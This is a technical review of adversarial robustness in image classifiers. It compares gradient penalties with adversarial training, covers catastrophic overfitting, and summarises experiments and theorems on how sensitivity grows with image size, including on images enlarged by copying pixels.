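A linear model classifies an image robustly only if the image's margin is larger than ε‖w‖₁. Because every linear model has a formula of this kind, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) began their analysis of adversarial training with linear models in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*.

We can use the formula to check the gradient penalty. With w = (2, −1, 2), a margin of 1 and ε = 0.1, the attack lowers the margin to 0.5 and raises the loss from 0.313 to 0.474, an increase of 0.161. The loss gradient has an ℓ1 norm of 1.345, so the penalty, ε times this norm, is 0.134. The penalty is smaller than the increase in loss because the loss gets steeper as the margin shrinks.

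Unlike the exact formula, the penalty also lets confident predictions reduce it almost to zero while ‖w‖₁ stays the same. This happens because the loss gradient is w multiplied by the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class, which shrinks as predictions become more confident.

Logistic regression also shows how adversarial training could remove dimension dependence. If images are enlarged by copying each pixel into a block of four, the score depends only on the sum of the four weights in each block. Weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2, 3, −2) both add up to 2, so they give the same score and the same clean loss, and minimising the clean loss alone favours neither. But they contribute 2 and 10 to ‖w‖₁, so the adversarial loss is lower for the even weights. The best adversarially trained linear classifier therefore loses no more margin on the enlarged images than on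 the originals.

### Tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Deep networks have no exact formula, so the equivalence needs experimental support. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many copies of a network with six convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, varying the training method and its strength. For some copies, they penalised the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient, or used Hein and Andriushchenko's cross-Lipschitz penalty, which penalises differences between the score gradients of every pair of classes. They trained others on adversarial images, using either seven-step PGD or one-step ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, and for the one-step attacks they averaged the adversarial loss with the clean loss.

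Training with each loss-gradient penalty gave almost the same gradient norms, vulnerability and accuracy as training on the attack it should correspond to. After Simon-Gabriel and colleagues rescaled the strengths by d^(1/p), the ℓ1 and ℓ2 versions nearly coincided as well. PGD training gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as the one-step methods and the loss-gradient penalties. At high strengths, the cross-Lipschitz penalty gave a clearly worse trade-off. This may be because it weights all pairs of classes equally, whereas the loss-gradient penalty mostly concerns classes to which the network gives appreciable probability for the image.

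The attack in this test could change each value by up to 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 grey levels. This is roughly a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, so a first-order approximation is likely to be more accurate here than at that budget.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tested the equivalence on ImageNet at 224×224 pixels, with budgets up to the standard 4 grey levels. They trained a Swin transformer with an ℓ1 gradient penalty on clean images only, and compared it with the same network after adversarial training with three-step PGD at 4 levels. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

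| Training | Clean accuracy | Budget of 1 level | 2 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ1 gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Three-step PGD | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

At 4 levels, the penalty gave 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in about 63% of the computing time. For this result, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues weighted the penalty, relative to the clean loss, 1.5 times as heavily as the first-order formula prescribes. The adversarially trained network had large gradients on most of the clean images that it misclassified, while the penalised network had small gradients on many of them.

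The penalty worked only with smooth activation functions. On a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, it gave 6.8% robust accuracy with ReLUs and 30.0% with GELUs, which are similar but have no kink at zero. Adversarial training gave 31.6% and 32.6% respectively. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the failure to the kinks. The input gradient of a ReLU network jumps from one linear piece to the next, so the gradient's derivatives are of little use for reducing it. Yet the penalty matched adversarial training on the CIFAR-10 networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, which also used ReLUs. The larger budget on ImageNet may explain the difference, since it requires a stronger penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that training could fail even with smooth activations if the optimiser or the initial learning rate was unsuitable.

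*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the attack with a penalty on a set of directions to which the network is most sensitive, recomputed at every step. This works for perturbations that are small relative to the image, but multi-step adversarial training is substantially better for large ones.

### Curvature and gradient masking

The gradient penalty uses the slope of the loss at the image itself, and the slope can change within the attack budget. The next term in the approximation describes this change:

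L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Doubling the perturbation doubles the slope term but quadruples the curvature term, so the penalty should become less accurate as the budget grows. The ImageNet results fit this. The gap between the penalty and adversarial training was 0.4 percentage points at 1 grey level, 1.2 at 2 levels and 4.5 at 4 levels. Part of that pattern may come from the training budget, since the PGD network might have done better at 1 and 2 levels if its training attack had been that small. In tests with 100-step PGD at budgets up to 32 levels, the gap kept growing with the budget but stayed below 10 points.

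Image size could also make the approximation worse. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation of 4 grey levels per value has an ℓ2 length of 0.87 for a 32×32 colour image and 6.1 for a 224×224 one. The perturbation is seven times as long for the larger image, which leaves more room for the gradient to change along it. But the loss surface may also be smoother in the larger input space, so the greater distance doesn't prove that the gradient changes more.

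PGD partly corrects for curvature because it computes a new gradient after each step. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest this is one reason iterative training tends to work better than one-step training, given the larger gradients they found around their enlarged test images.

In the worst case, the loss gradient at an image is no guide to the image's vulnerability. This happens under gradient masking, when the gradients near an image are too small or too misleading for an attack to follow, even though adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured what seems to be a mild form of it in an ordinary ResNet-50. Ten-step PGD failed on about 25 of 10,000 ImageNet images, and the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient was 0.03 on those images, compared with about 3,000 on the rest. These images were no safer than the others, because AutoAttack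 reduced the network's accuracy to zero. The network was presumably so confident about them that its loss was almost flat, which is the same loophole as in the logistic regression penalty.

Any defence that works by shrinking gradients risks masking them, because a network can have a small gradient at every training image and large gradients a short distance away. One check is to craft adversarial examples on a different network and see whether they transfer. If they fool the defended network more often than attacks that use its own gradients, those gradients are probably masked. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* reports that, with its penalty, attacks using the network's own gradients succeed more often than transferred ones, as one would expect from a genuine defence.

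### Catastrophic overfitting

Masking can also arise during adversarial training. In one-step adversarial training, accuracy under PGD can suddenly drop to zero, even on the training images, a failure that *Fast is better than free* (2020) named catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under the one-step attack stays high or rises, so the failure doesn't show up in the training loss.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse almost batch by batch in an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8 grey levels. Over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed, the direction of the one-step attack drifted away from that of PGD, and the cosine between them (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) fell from 0.79 to 0.32. During the collapse in one run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44%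 to 11% within 100 batches, the cosine fell to zero, and accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. By then the one-step attack no longer raised the loss, so the network was in effect training on clean images.

Even a weak iterative attack, PGD with three steps of 2 levels, did not reveal the collapse. Measured accuracy under this attack rose to 86% while the ten-step version was defeating the network.

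In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) examined the shape of the loss after such a collapse by moving images different distances along the one-step attack direction. The network classified most images correctly when they were moved 6 grey levels but failed on many when they were moved only 2. Training had always used the same distance, and the network had learned to classify images correctly at that distance but not at shorter ones. They call this epsilon overfitting and show that varying the step size during training helps to prevent it.

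Other researchers describe the collapse differently. Pan interpolated between averaged weights that were still robust and the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole path, while robustness fell by 69–77%. On this account, the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so nothing corrects the drift. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that the network almost completely loses features that several classes share. These accounts describe different things (the loss surface, the weights and the features), so they could all be correct, but none establishes what starts the collapse.

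The role of the random start is similarly unclear. According to *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delays the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about the 20th pass through the training data to the 70th, but doesn't prevent it. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes that random starts help a network recover from collapses rather than avoid them. It tested this by training a network without the random start and switching to PGD for a few batches after each collapse. The network collapsed several times but still ended up robust.

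Several remedies keep the gradient used by the one-step attack representative of the gradients around it. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) adds a penalty that keeps gradients near an image aligned with one another, which requires double backpropagation. Teymourian and colleagues compare two gradients that training already computes, one before and one after the attack step. In one run, their measure began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under one-step and PGD attacks visibly diverged. They use a related measure to adjust the step size. Pan instead resets the weights to their running average when accuracy under PGD drops.

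One-step ℓ∞ training and an ℓ1 gradient penalty have the same objective to first order, but they can differ greatly in stability. One-step training is prone to catastrophic overfitting without a random start, whereas Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not need a random start to keep their penalty stable. The methods differ because the penalty measures the slope at the image, while one-step training measures the loss at a single point some distance away.

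### Why adversarial training should remove the growth with d

The gradient-penalty view suggests that adversarial training should make sensitivity independent of image size. The argument has four premises:

1. The damage from small perturbations is mostly first-order, so it depends on the size of the loss gradient.
2. Adversarial training penalises this first-order damage, and the penalty is larger for larger images.
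3. An accurate network with small gradients exists at every image size, and training can reach it.
4. Small gradients on the training images carry over to new images.

Sensitivity still grows with d in several experiments, so at least one premise must fail there.

At small budgets, there is good evidence that the damage is mostly first-order. In the CIFAR-10 test, gradient penalties worked as well as PGD training, even against iterative attacks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also compared gradient norms with vulnerability on enlarged images, using a budget of about a fifth of a grey level. Vulnerability rose with the gradient norm at the same rate for images of 32, 64 and 128 pixels a side, and slightly more slowly at 256. Larger images were no more vulnerable than smaller ones with the same gradient norm, which is evidence against curvature as the cause of the growth in vulnerability with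 d.

At 4 grey levels the premise is weaker but still roughly right, since a penalty on clean gradients gave most of the benefit of adversarial training on ImageNet. A result from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues fits the premise less well. They trained a network to align its score gradients with the edges in the image, without penalising the size of the gradients, and the network reached 35.0% robust accuracy. The gradients may have shrunk as a side effect, but their direction could also matter in a way the first-order formula leaves out.

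Adversarial training shrinks the gradients of the loss. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient in publicly available ImageNet networks. It was 3,013 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 57 for an adversarially trained one. For the base-size Swin transformer, it was 3,892 with ordinary training and 37 with adversarial training.

The penalty is also larger for larger images at initialisation. Its coefficient ε is the same at every size under an ℓ∞ budget, but the gradient norm it multiplies grows with √d. A logistic classifier with random initial weights has a clean loss of 0.69 on an image at its decision boundary. With a budget of 0.01 standard deviations of the pixel values, the penalty is about 0.22 for a 32×32 colour image and 1.6 for a 224×224 one. For the larger image, lowering the gradient would reduce the objective more than fitting the label would.

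Adversarial training penalizes large gradients only as long as the attack stays close to the true maximum. One-step training can lose this penalty altogether, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. That is unlikely to have caused the growth with d that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured, because the growth persisted under PGD training. A milder version of the problem could still occur with PGD. Each signed step moves every pixel at once, so PGD needs no more steps to cross the permitted region of a large image than of a small one. But if the loss curves more along the way in a large image, the same number of steps would find a weaker attack, and the penalty would be too small.

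Neither premise seems to fail badly enough at small perturbation budgets to explain why sensitivity still grows with image size. More likely, accurate networks with small gradients don't exist for larger images, training doesn't find them, or the gradients are small on the training images but not on new ones.

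## Experiments on small images enlarged by copying pixels

One possible reason sensitivity still grows with image size is that no accurate network with small gradients exists for large images. Researchers can rule this out for large images made by copying each pixel of a small image into a square block. This adds input dimensions without making the picture harder to recognise.

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by copying pixels, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did the same with CIFAR-10 photographs. Their experiments largely agree, though their conclusions seem to conflict. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reported that vulnerability grows with image size and that adversarial training dampens the growth, while Shafahi and colleagues argued that size and robustness need not be fundamentally linked. The experiments differ mainly in how strong the adversarial training was and in how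 the researchers measured perturbations.

### Why copying pixels sets no new limit

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi and colleagues proved that the best achievable robustness per pixel is the same for enlarged images as for the originals. Suppose that, for every classifier of the original digits, an ℓ2 perturbation of at most ε is enough to produce a wrong label on at least a share p of the images in some class. Their Theorem 5 states that when the width and height grow by a factor of b, the same is true of every classifier of the enlarged digits, with bε in place of ε. The converse also holds.

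The proof turns a classifier for one size into a classifier for the other:

1. Take any classifier for enlarged digits, and use it on original digits by enlarging them first. By assumption, perturbations of length ε fool this combination on a share p of the images. Enlarging makes b² copies of every changed value, which multiplies the length of the perturbation by √(b²) = b. The classifier for enlarged digits has therefore given a wrong label after a perturbation of length bε.
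2. Take any classifier for original digits, and use it on enlarged digits by averaging each block first. Averaging recovers a clean digit exactly, and it shrinks a perturbation of length bε to at most ε. If bε is enough to fool the combination, ε is enough to fool the classifier for original digits.

For b = 2, changing one original pixel by 0.01 changes four pixels of the enlarged image by 0.01 each, for a total ℓ2 length of 0.02. An attacker could instead change the four pixels in a block by (0.01, −0.01, 0.01, −0.01), which has the same length, but these changes average to zero and have no effect on a classifier that averages each block first.

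Shafahi and colleagues note that the argument works for any collection of images and for other norms. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the two limits are equal without rescaling.

The theorem concerns the best possible classifiers, but training may produce a worse one, and the gradient shows how much worse. If an attacker had to change all copies of a pixel together, the loss would change at a rate equal to the sum of the gradient entries in that block. If the attacker can change each copy separately, the rate is the sum of their absolute values. For example, enlarging a 32×32 image to 256×256 turns each pixel into an 8×8 block. If all 64 gradient entries in a block have magnitude m and random signs, their sum is typically about 8m, while their absolute values add up to 64m. Changing the copies separately then makes the attack about eight times as strong, which matches the √d growth between these two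 sizes. If all the entries in a block have the same sign, the two rates are equal and the attacker gains nothing by changing the copies separately.

As with logistic regression on copied pixels, ordinary training gives a network no direct reason to make the signs agree, but adversarial training does.

### Enlarged digits

Shafahi and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits with 28, 56 and 112 pixels per side. They changed only the fully connected layer, to accept the larger input, and attacked the networks with 100 steps of PGD.

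After ordinary training, the networks for larger digits were far easier to fool, even when the perturbation was measured by its ℓ2 length. Their tolerance per pixel therefore fell faster than the √d rate. At that rate, going from 28 to 112 pixels per side would have cut tolerance per pixel fourfold and left ℓ2 tolerance unchanged. The architecture may have contributed to their vulnerability, since larger digits feed a larger fully connected layer.

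After adversarial training, the tolerated ℓ2 perturbation doubled each time the image's side length doubled, so the tolerated change per pixel was the same at every size.

Theorem 5 predicts this doubling for the best possible classifiers. The adversarially trained networks also went abruptly from robust to vulnerable as the perturbation passed a critical length, as another of the paper's theorems predicts. Shafahi and colleagues therefore suspect that these networks are near the fundamental limit. The doubling is good evidence that adversarial training removed the growth with d, but on its own it is weak evidence that the networks are near the limit, because networks with half the best possible tolerance at every size would show the same doubling.

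### Enlarged photographs

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256. At each of the four sizes, they trained one network normally and twelve with PGD training of increasing strength, for 52 networks in total.

Changing the image size usually means changing the network too, so the experiments used comparable networks, each with eight convolutional layers with 64 channels and the same number of parameters. The convolutions were dilated: a filter skips a fixed number of pixels between the ones it uses and so covers a wider area with the same weights. With dilation factors of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the filters covered about the same part of the picture at every size. On copied pixels, a filter in the first layer even uses the same values at every size. The networks shrank the image by max pooling, which the theorems about untrained networks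 do not cover, so those theorems did not guarantee √d growth here.

To measure vulnerability, they attacked test images with their own version of PGD, which started from a random point and could change each value by up to 0.08% of the pixel range. They averaged the results over the last 20 passes through the training data.

After ordinary training, the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient on test images grew linearly with √d, and vulnerability rose with it. Weak adversarial training reduced the slope, and stronger training reduced it further until the norm no longer grew with √d. On the training images, the norm became independent of image size even without adversarial training.

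Clean accuracy depended on the strength of the adversarial training but not on image size. As the strength increased, accuracy hardly changed at first, then began to fall at about the strength where sensitivity had nearly stopped growing with d. Accuracy lay roughly between 78% and 88% over the whole range of strengths.

Among weakly trained networks, those for larger images were more vulnerable at the same accuracy. But once training had made vulnerability low, networks for all four image sizes, from 32×32 to 256×256 pixels, were equally accurate at the same vulnerability. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compare this to a network that first shrinks every image back to 32×32 pixels. Their measurements show that the networks performed as well as such a network would, but not that the trained filters average the copied pixels.

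At every image size, there is a network without this growth in sensitivity, and strong adversarial training finds one. The growth on enlarged images must therefore come from training, and neither the data nor the number of dimensions makes it unavoidable.

The experiment trained only one network for each combination of image size and strength of adversarial training. The error bars show variation over the last 20 passes of a single run, so repeated runs might vary more. The results also depend on the length of training. At 256 pixels, with weak or no adversarial training, the cross-entropy loss on test images began to rise after 40 to 50 passes, while the error rate kept falling. Vulnerability rose with the loss, so the networks were much harder to fool when the loss was lowest than after about 200 passes. The reported growth in vulnerability with image size was measured after long training.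 Stopping earlier would have made the networks for the largest images less vulnerable and might have changed the slope.

### How strong was the adversarial training?

The strength of the adversarial training determines whether this experiment supports the claim that sensitivity still grows after such training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give the attack budget as a percentage of the pixel range, but training strengths in normalised units, in which the pixel values have a standard deviation of 1 instead of about 0.2. Comparing a training strength with other budgets therefore means multiplying it by 0.2.

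| ℓ∞ budget | Normalised units | Share of the pixel range | Grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest adversarial training | 0.0001 | 0.002% | 0.005 |
| Attack that measured vulnerability | 0.004 | 0.08% | 0.2 |
| Strongest adversarial training | 0.056 | 1.1% | 2.9 |
| Customary budget for CIFAR-10 | 0.157 | 3.1% | 8 |

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reported that the growth had nearly disappeared at a training strength of about 0.0005. This equals 0.03 grey levels if the figure is in normalised units, like their other training strengths, or 0.13 grey levels if it is on the scale from 0 to 1. The usual budget of 8 grey levels is about 300 times as large in the first case and about 60 times as large in the second.

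The adversarial training that still left sensitivity clearly growing with image size was therefore much weaker than any normally used as a defence. For enlarged images, this experiment does not support the claim that the growth remains after adversarial training of ordinary strength. It suggests the opposite, although even the strongest training tested used only about a third of the usual budget.

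Sensitivity stopped growing with image size only at about the point where accuracy began to fall, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues stress that many adversarial examples were still invisible to people at that point. The loss of accuracy doesn't change the conclusion above, because adversarial training at the customary budget normally reduces accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, lost about eight percentage points of clean accuracy.

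A more serious limitation is that the test attack changed pixels by only 0.2 grey levels, about one fortieth of the customary 8. Saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would usually erase such a small change through rounding. There was a good reason to use a small attack, since at 8 grey levels the vulnerability of the undefended networks would have been near 100% at every image size, hiding any growth. With the smaller attack, it stayed at or below about 30%.

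Results for the small attack may not hold for larger perturbations. A network might react equally to changes of 0.2 grey levels at every image size but still be easier to fool with changes of 8 levels when the image is large, if its loss curves more over the longer distance. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did not test this. Shafahi and colleagues partly filled the gap by increasing the perturbation of the enlarged digits until the networks failed. They found the same tolerance per pixel at every size.

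The difference in training strength also explains most of the apparent conflict between the two experiments. Shafahi and colleagues followed the procedure of Mądry and colleagues, which allowed each MNIST pixel to change by up to 0.3 of the pixel range, or about 77 grey levels. If they kept that limit, their adversarial training was about 27 times as strong as the strongest in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Such strong training is possible on MNIST because the digits are almost purely black and white, and stay readable after changes that would ruin a photograph.

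In their MNIST experiment, Shafahi and colleagues compared ordinary training with very strong adversarial training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tried many strengths in between. Both groups found that sensitivity grew with image size after ordinary training but not after strong adversarial training. After adversarial training, sensitivity grew only at the weak strengths, which only Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested.

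### What real large images add

Copying pixels does not change the content of an image, so it cannot show how content affects robustness. To study this, Shafahi and colleagues compared networks trained on MNIST digits enlarged to 56×56 pixels (d = 3,136) with networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs (d = 3,072). Both datasets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training.

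Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater complexity of photographs, whose neighbouring pixels are less strongly correlated. The comparison cannot isolate that cause, because photographs and digits differ in many other ways, including colour. But it does rule out input dimension as the explanation for the gap between these two collections, so a difference between small digits and large photographs may not be due entirely to size.

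Real 256×256 photographs also contain fine detail that enlarged 32×32 images lack, which matters for Theorem 5. Averaging the blocks of an enlarged image recovers the original exactly, but averaging the same blocks in a real photograph discards fur, lettering and thin edges, which a classifier may need to tell two classes apart. A network for real photographs may therefore have to give up accuracy to gain the robustness that averaging provides, while a network for enlarged images loses no accuracy. Fine detail could also help robustness by giving the network more evidence for the correct class. Experiments with copied pixels can't show which effect is stronger.

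Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the enlarged-digit experiment inconclusive because its setting is so simple. They shrank large photographs instead of enlarging small ones, so that their larger images contained real detail.

### A later experiment with grey borders

The closest experiment to a replication is in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* by Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), who enlarged MNIST digits by adding a uniform grey border instead of copying pixels. A border three pixels wide turns a 28×28 digit into a 34×34 image and raises d from 784 to 1,156. The border is the same in every image, so it contains no information about the digit.

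Grey borders make ℓ2 budgets easier to compare than copied pixels do. Adding the same border to two images doesn't change the distance between them, so the same budget works at any image width. The best possible robustness doesn't change either, because a classifier could crop the border, along with anything the attacker changed there.

Haldar and colleagues trained convolutional networks on these images without adversarial training. As the border widened, the ℓ2 perturbation needed to reduce accuracy to a low level shrank and then levelled off. The networks also became easier to fool with ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ∞ result was similar on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, when averaged over 30 training runs with different random seeds. Ordinary training therefore makes networks more sensitive as pixels are added, even when those pixels are constant and useless. This agrees with both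 earlier experiments.

Haldar and colleagues did not try adversarial training on these images, but they predicted its effect. They view it as ordinary training on attacked images. The attack can also change the border pixels, so the border is no longer always the same, and the network learns not to react to it. They therefore expect strong enough adversarial training to remove the extra vulnerability that comes from the added dimensions, as it did on enlarged digits and photographs. They also expect it to need many more training examples, because the attacked images can vary in every input dimension.

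As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the adversarial training in either of the two copying experiments. The most useful repeat would train networks on enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs with a perturbation budget of 8 grey levels, then attack them with the same budget. This would take little new programming, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues have released their code, including a configuration for the enlarged photographs.

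## Proofs about training data confined to few directions

Enlarging a 32×32 colour photograph to 256×256 pixels by copying each pixel gives an image with 196,608 values, but only 3,072 of them can vary independently, so all such images lie in a 3,072-dimensional subspace. Moving an image in any of the other 193,536 directions makes copies of the same pixel differ, which never happens in the training images. Several groups have proved that ordinary training leaves a network sensitive to changes in directions like these. Their proofs may explain why sensitivity grew with the size of enlarged images after ordinary training, and why strong adversarial training removed the growth.

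### Weights that ordinary training never changes

For a neuron in the first layer with weight vector w, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is the image x times a single number, which depends on the rest of the network. This has four consequences:

1. Each step of gradient descent changes w by a combination of training images.
2. If all training images lie in a subspace, so does every step. The part of w orthogonal to the subspace (at right angles to it) keeps its random initial value, however long training lasts.
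3. That part has no effect on the output for any image in the subspace, so neither the training loss nor the accuracy on new images of the same kind reveals it.
4. An attacker can perturb an image in an orthogonal direction, and the untrained part of w then changes the output.

The smallest example is an image of two pixels that are always equal. Suppose a neuron starts with weights (0.9, −0.5), and fitting the labels requires weights that add up to 1. Every training image has the form (a, a), so each training step changes both weights by the same amount. Training ends at (1.2, −0.2), and the difference between the weights stays at 1.4. Weights of (0.5, 0.5) would give the same output on every training image. But an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.1 can shift the output by 0.14 with the trained weights, by raising one pixel and lowering the other. With the equal weights, the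 attacker can shift it by at most 0.1.

### Theorems for a linear subspace

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that this mechanism makes trained networks vulnerable. Their network has m hidden ReLU neurons and one output N(x), whose sign gives the class. The first-layer weights start as independent normal values with variance 1/d and are trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss, while the output weights stay fixed at ±1/√m. The training images lie in a linear subspace of dimension d − ℓ, so ℓ is the number of empty directions.

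Theorem 4.1 concerns the gradient of the output at any image in the subspace. If k of the m neurons are active there, the orthogonal part of the gradient has an ℓ2 norm of at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). With half the neurons active and nearly all directions empty, the bound is about 0.5. It holds for any labels, any number of training images and any length of training.

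The formula comes from adding up random vectors. The untrained part of each weight vector has a squared length of about ℓ/d, and each active neuron multiplies it by ±1/√m. Training never uses the untrained parts, so they remain independent of everything the network learns. After this scaling, their squared lengths therefore add up to about kℓ/(md), and the proof loosens the bound by a factor of two so that it holds with high probability.

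Theorem 5.1 gives a perturbation that flips the sign of the output and so changes the label. A large gradient alone does not guarantee that a small perturbation can do this. The ℓ2 length needed is at most 8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ), where k′ is the number of active neurons that oppose the current prediction. The perturbation points along a signed sum of the untrained parts of the weights, which raises the input of every neuron that opposes the prediction and lowers the input of every neuron that supports it. The same direction, up to sign, therefore works for all images, and only the length differs.

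Melamed and colleagues estimate that training effectively stops once the outputs for the images nearest the class boundary reach about log² d, because the loss is then almost flat. The perturbation needed for those images has a length of the same order, so for large d it is far shorter than the image, whose length is about √d. The constants weaken this conclusion at realistic sizes. If a quarter of the neurons count towards k′, the bound on the perturbation's length is about 45 times the output, while an enlarged 256×256 image has a length of about 443. The theorem also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), which allows only about 260 hidden neurons for those images. They regard this requirement as a limitation of their technique.

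They also proved that two simple changes reduce the orthogonal gradient. One is to start with smaller weights. If the initial standard deviation is β, the orthogonal gradient is at most β√(2kℓ/m), so lowering β from 1/√d to about 1/d lowers this bound to about 1/√d. An attacker would then need a perturbation about as long as the image. Smaller initial weights help only once the network is trained, because training rebuilds the output within the subspace and leaves the orthogonal part small.

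The other change is ℓ2 regularisation, which adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. With step size η and penalty strength λ, each step multiplies the untrained part of the weights by 1 − ηλ. At the ordinary settings η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the untrained part halves about every 14,000 steps.

Melamed and colleagues shrank the first layer's initial weights in a three-layer network, using MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. This made the network harder to fool with perturbations orthogonal to those dimensions and with unrestricted ones, but had almost no effect on attacks confined to the 32 dimensions.

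### The gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension

In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar and colleagues objected that untrained weights matter only because training stops early. Under the logistic loss, once the network fits the data, the trained part of the weights grows without limit while the untrained part stays the same size, so the untrained share shrinks towards zero.

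Their own theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks that have trained to convergence in both layers. It assumes that the images form clusters, and that within each cluster they vary in only s dimensions, the intrinsic dimension. The input, or ambient, dimension is d, and the dimension gap is g = d − s. Each cluster also has a small random offset, with variance τ² per input value, that extends into the otherwise empty directions. Because the offset is the same for every image in a cluster, the network can use it like a bias term, and the weights that respond to it do not vanish at convergence.

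Such a network classifies new images correctly with high probability, whatever the size of the gap. But Theorem 4.2 shows that a perturbation in the empty directions, with ℓ∞ size at most of order s√(log g)/(gτ), changes the label. If the offsets are as large as the assumptions allow, τ² is of order s/d, and for a large gap the bound becomes roughly √(s·log g/d). Apart from the logarithm, the tolerated change per pixel falls as 1/√d, the same rate as for untrained networks, while the ℓ2 size of the perturbation levels off at a constant.

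In simulations with an intrinsic dimension of 100, Haldar and colleagues found that smaller initial weights or weight decay (a form of ℓ2 regularisation) helped only slightly, and vulnerability still rose with the gap. However, their simulated data contained cluster offsets. Copied pixels have none, because the difference between two copies is exactly zero in every image. Of these two possible causes of vulnerability, only the untrained weights apply to enlarged images, and their influence should fade during very long training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues instead saw vulnerability rise late in training on their largest enlarged photographs. The fading may be too slow to notice in 200 passes, but untrained weights alone would not explain a rise.

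### Adversarial training on enlarged images

Adversarial training adds data in the empty directions. In the two-pixel example, the trained weights were (1.2, −0.2). To lower the output for an image of the positive class, the attacker changes (a, a) to (a − 0.1, a + 0.1). The next training step adds a multiple of this attacked image to the weights, so the first weight increases less than the second and their difference shrinks. For the negative class, the attacked image is (a + 0.1, a − 0.1) and the step subtracts a multiple of it, which also shrinks the difference. This continues until the weights no longer have opposite signs, for example at (1, 0). The best attack then moves both pixels the same way, and the second copy no longer helps the attacker.

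This is a two-pixel case of Haldar and colleagues' untested prediction that adversarial training removes the extra vulnerability. In their terms, attacked images fill all d dimensions, so the intrinsic dimension equals the ambient dimension. They also warn that training on images whose higher resolution adds no useful detail should make networks more vulnerable.

Neither group analysed images enlarged by copying, so applying the theorems to such images is an inference. The table uses Theorem 4.1 with half the neurons active. The last column is the gradient bound times the length of a perturbation that changes each value by 0.01.

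| Enlarged 32×32 colour image | Empty directions ℓ | Lower bound on the orthogonal gradient | First-order shift in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 (original) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 64×64 | 9,216 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 128×128 | 46,080 | 0.48 | 1.07 |
| 256×256 | 193,536 | 0.50 | 2.20 |

From 64×64 upwards, the gradient bound hardly changes, but the shift roughly doubles each time the side length doubles. This matches the √d growth that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured after ordinary training. The two-pixel example also suggests why weak adversarial training only reduced the growth. Each training step shrinks the difference between two weights in proportion to the attack budget, and the steps become negligible once the network classifies the attacked images confidently.

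The theorems do not apply directly to the convolutional networks in that experiment. Their first-layer filters received the same pixel values at every image size, so all the first-layer weights were trained despite the copying. The clean loss still did not penalise these networks for responding to differences between copies, but without untrained weights there is no proof that the response was strong. The mechanism fits the digit networks of Shafahi and colleagues better, because the fully connected layer in those networks probably received nearly identical values from neighbouring positions.

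### Photographs and data manifolds

Real images are not confined to an exact subspace, but most of their variation lies in few directions. Melamed and colleagues measured this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance in a dataset:

| Dataset | Input dimension | Components that carry 90% of the variance | Components that carry 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 86 | 153 |
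| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 98 | 216 |

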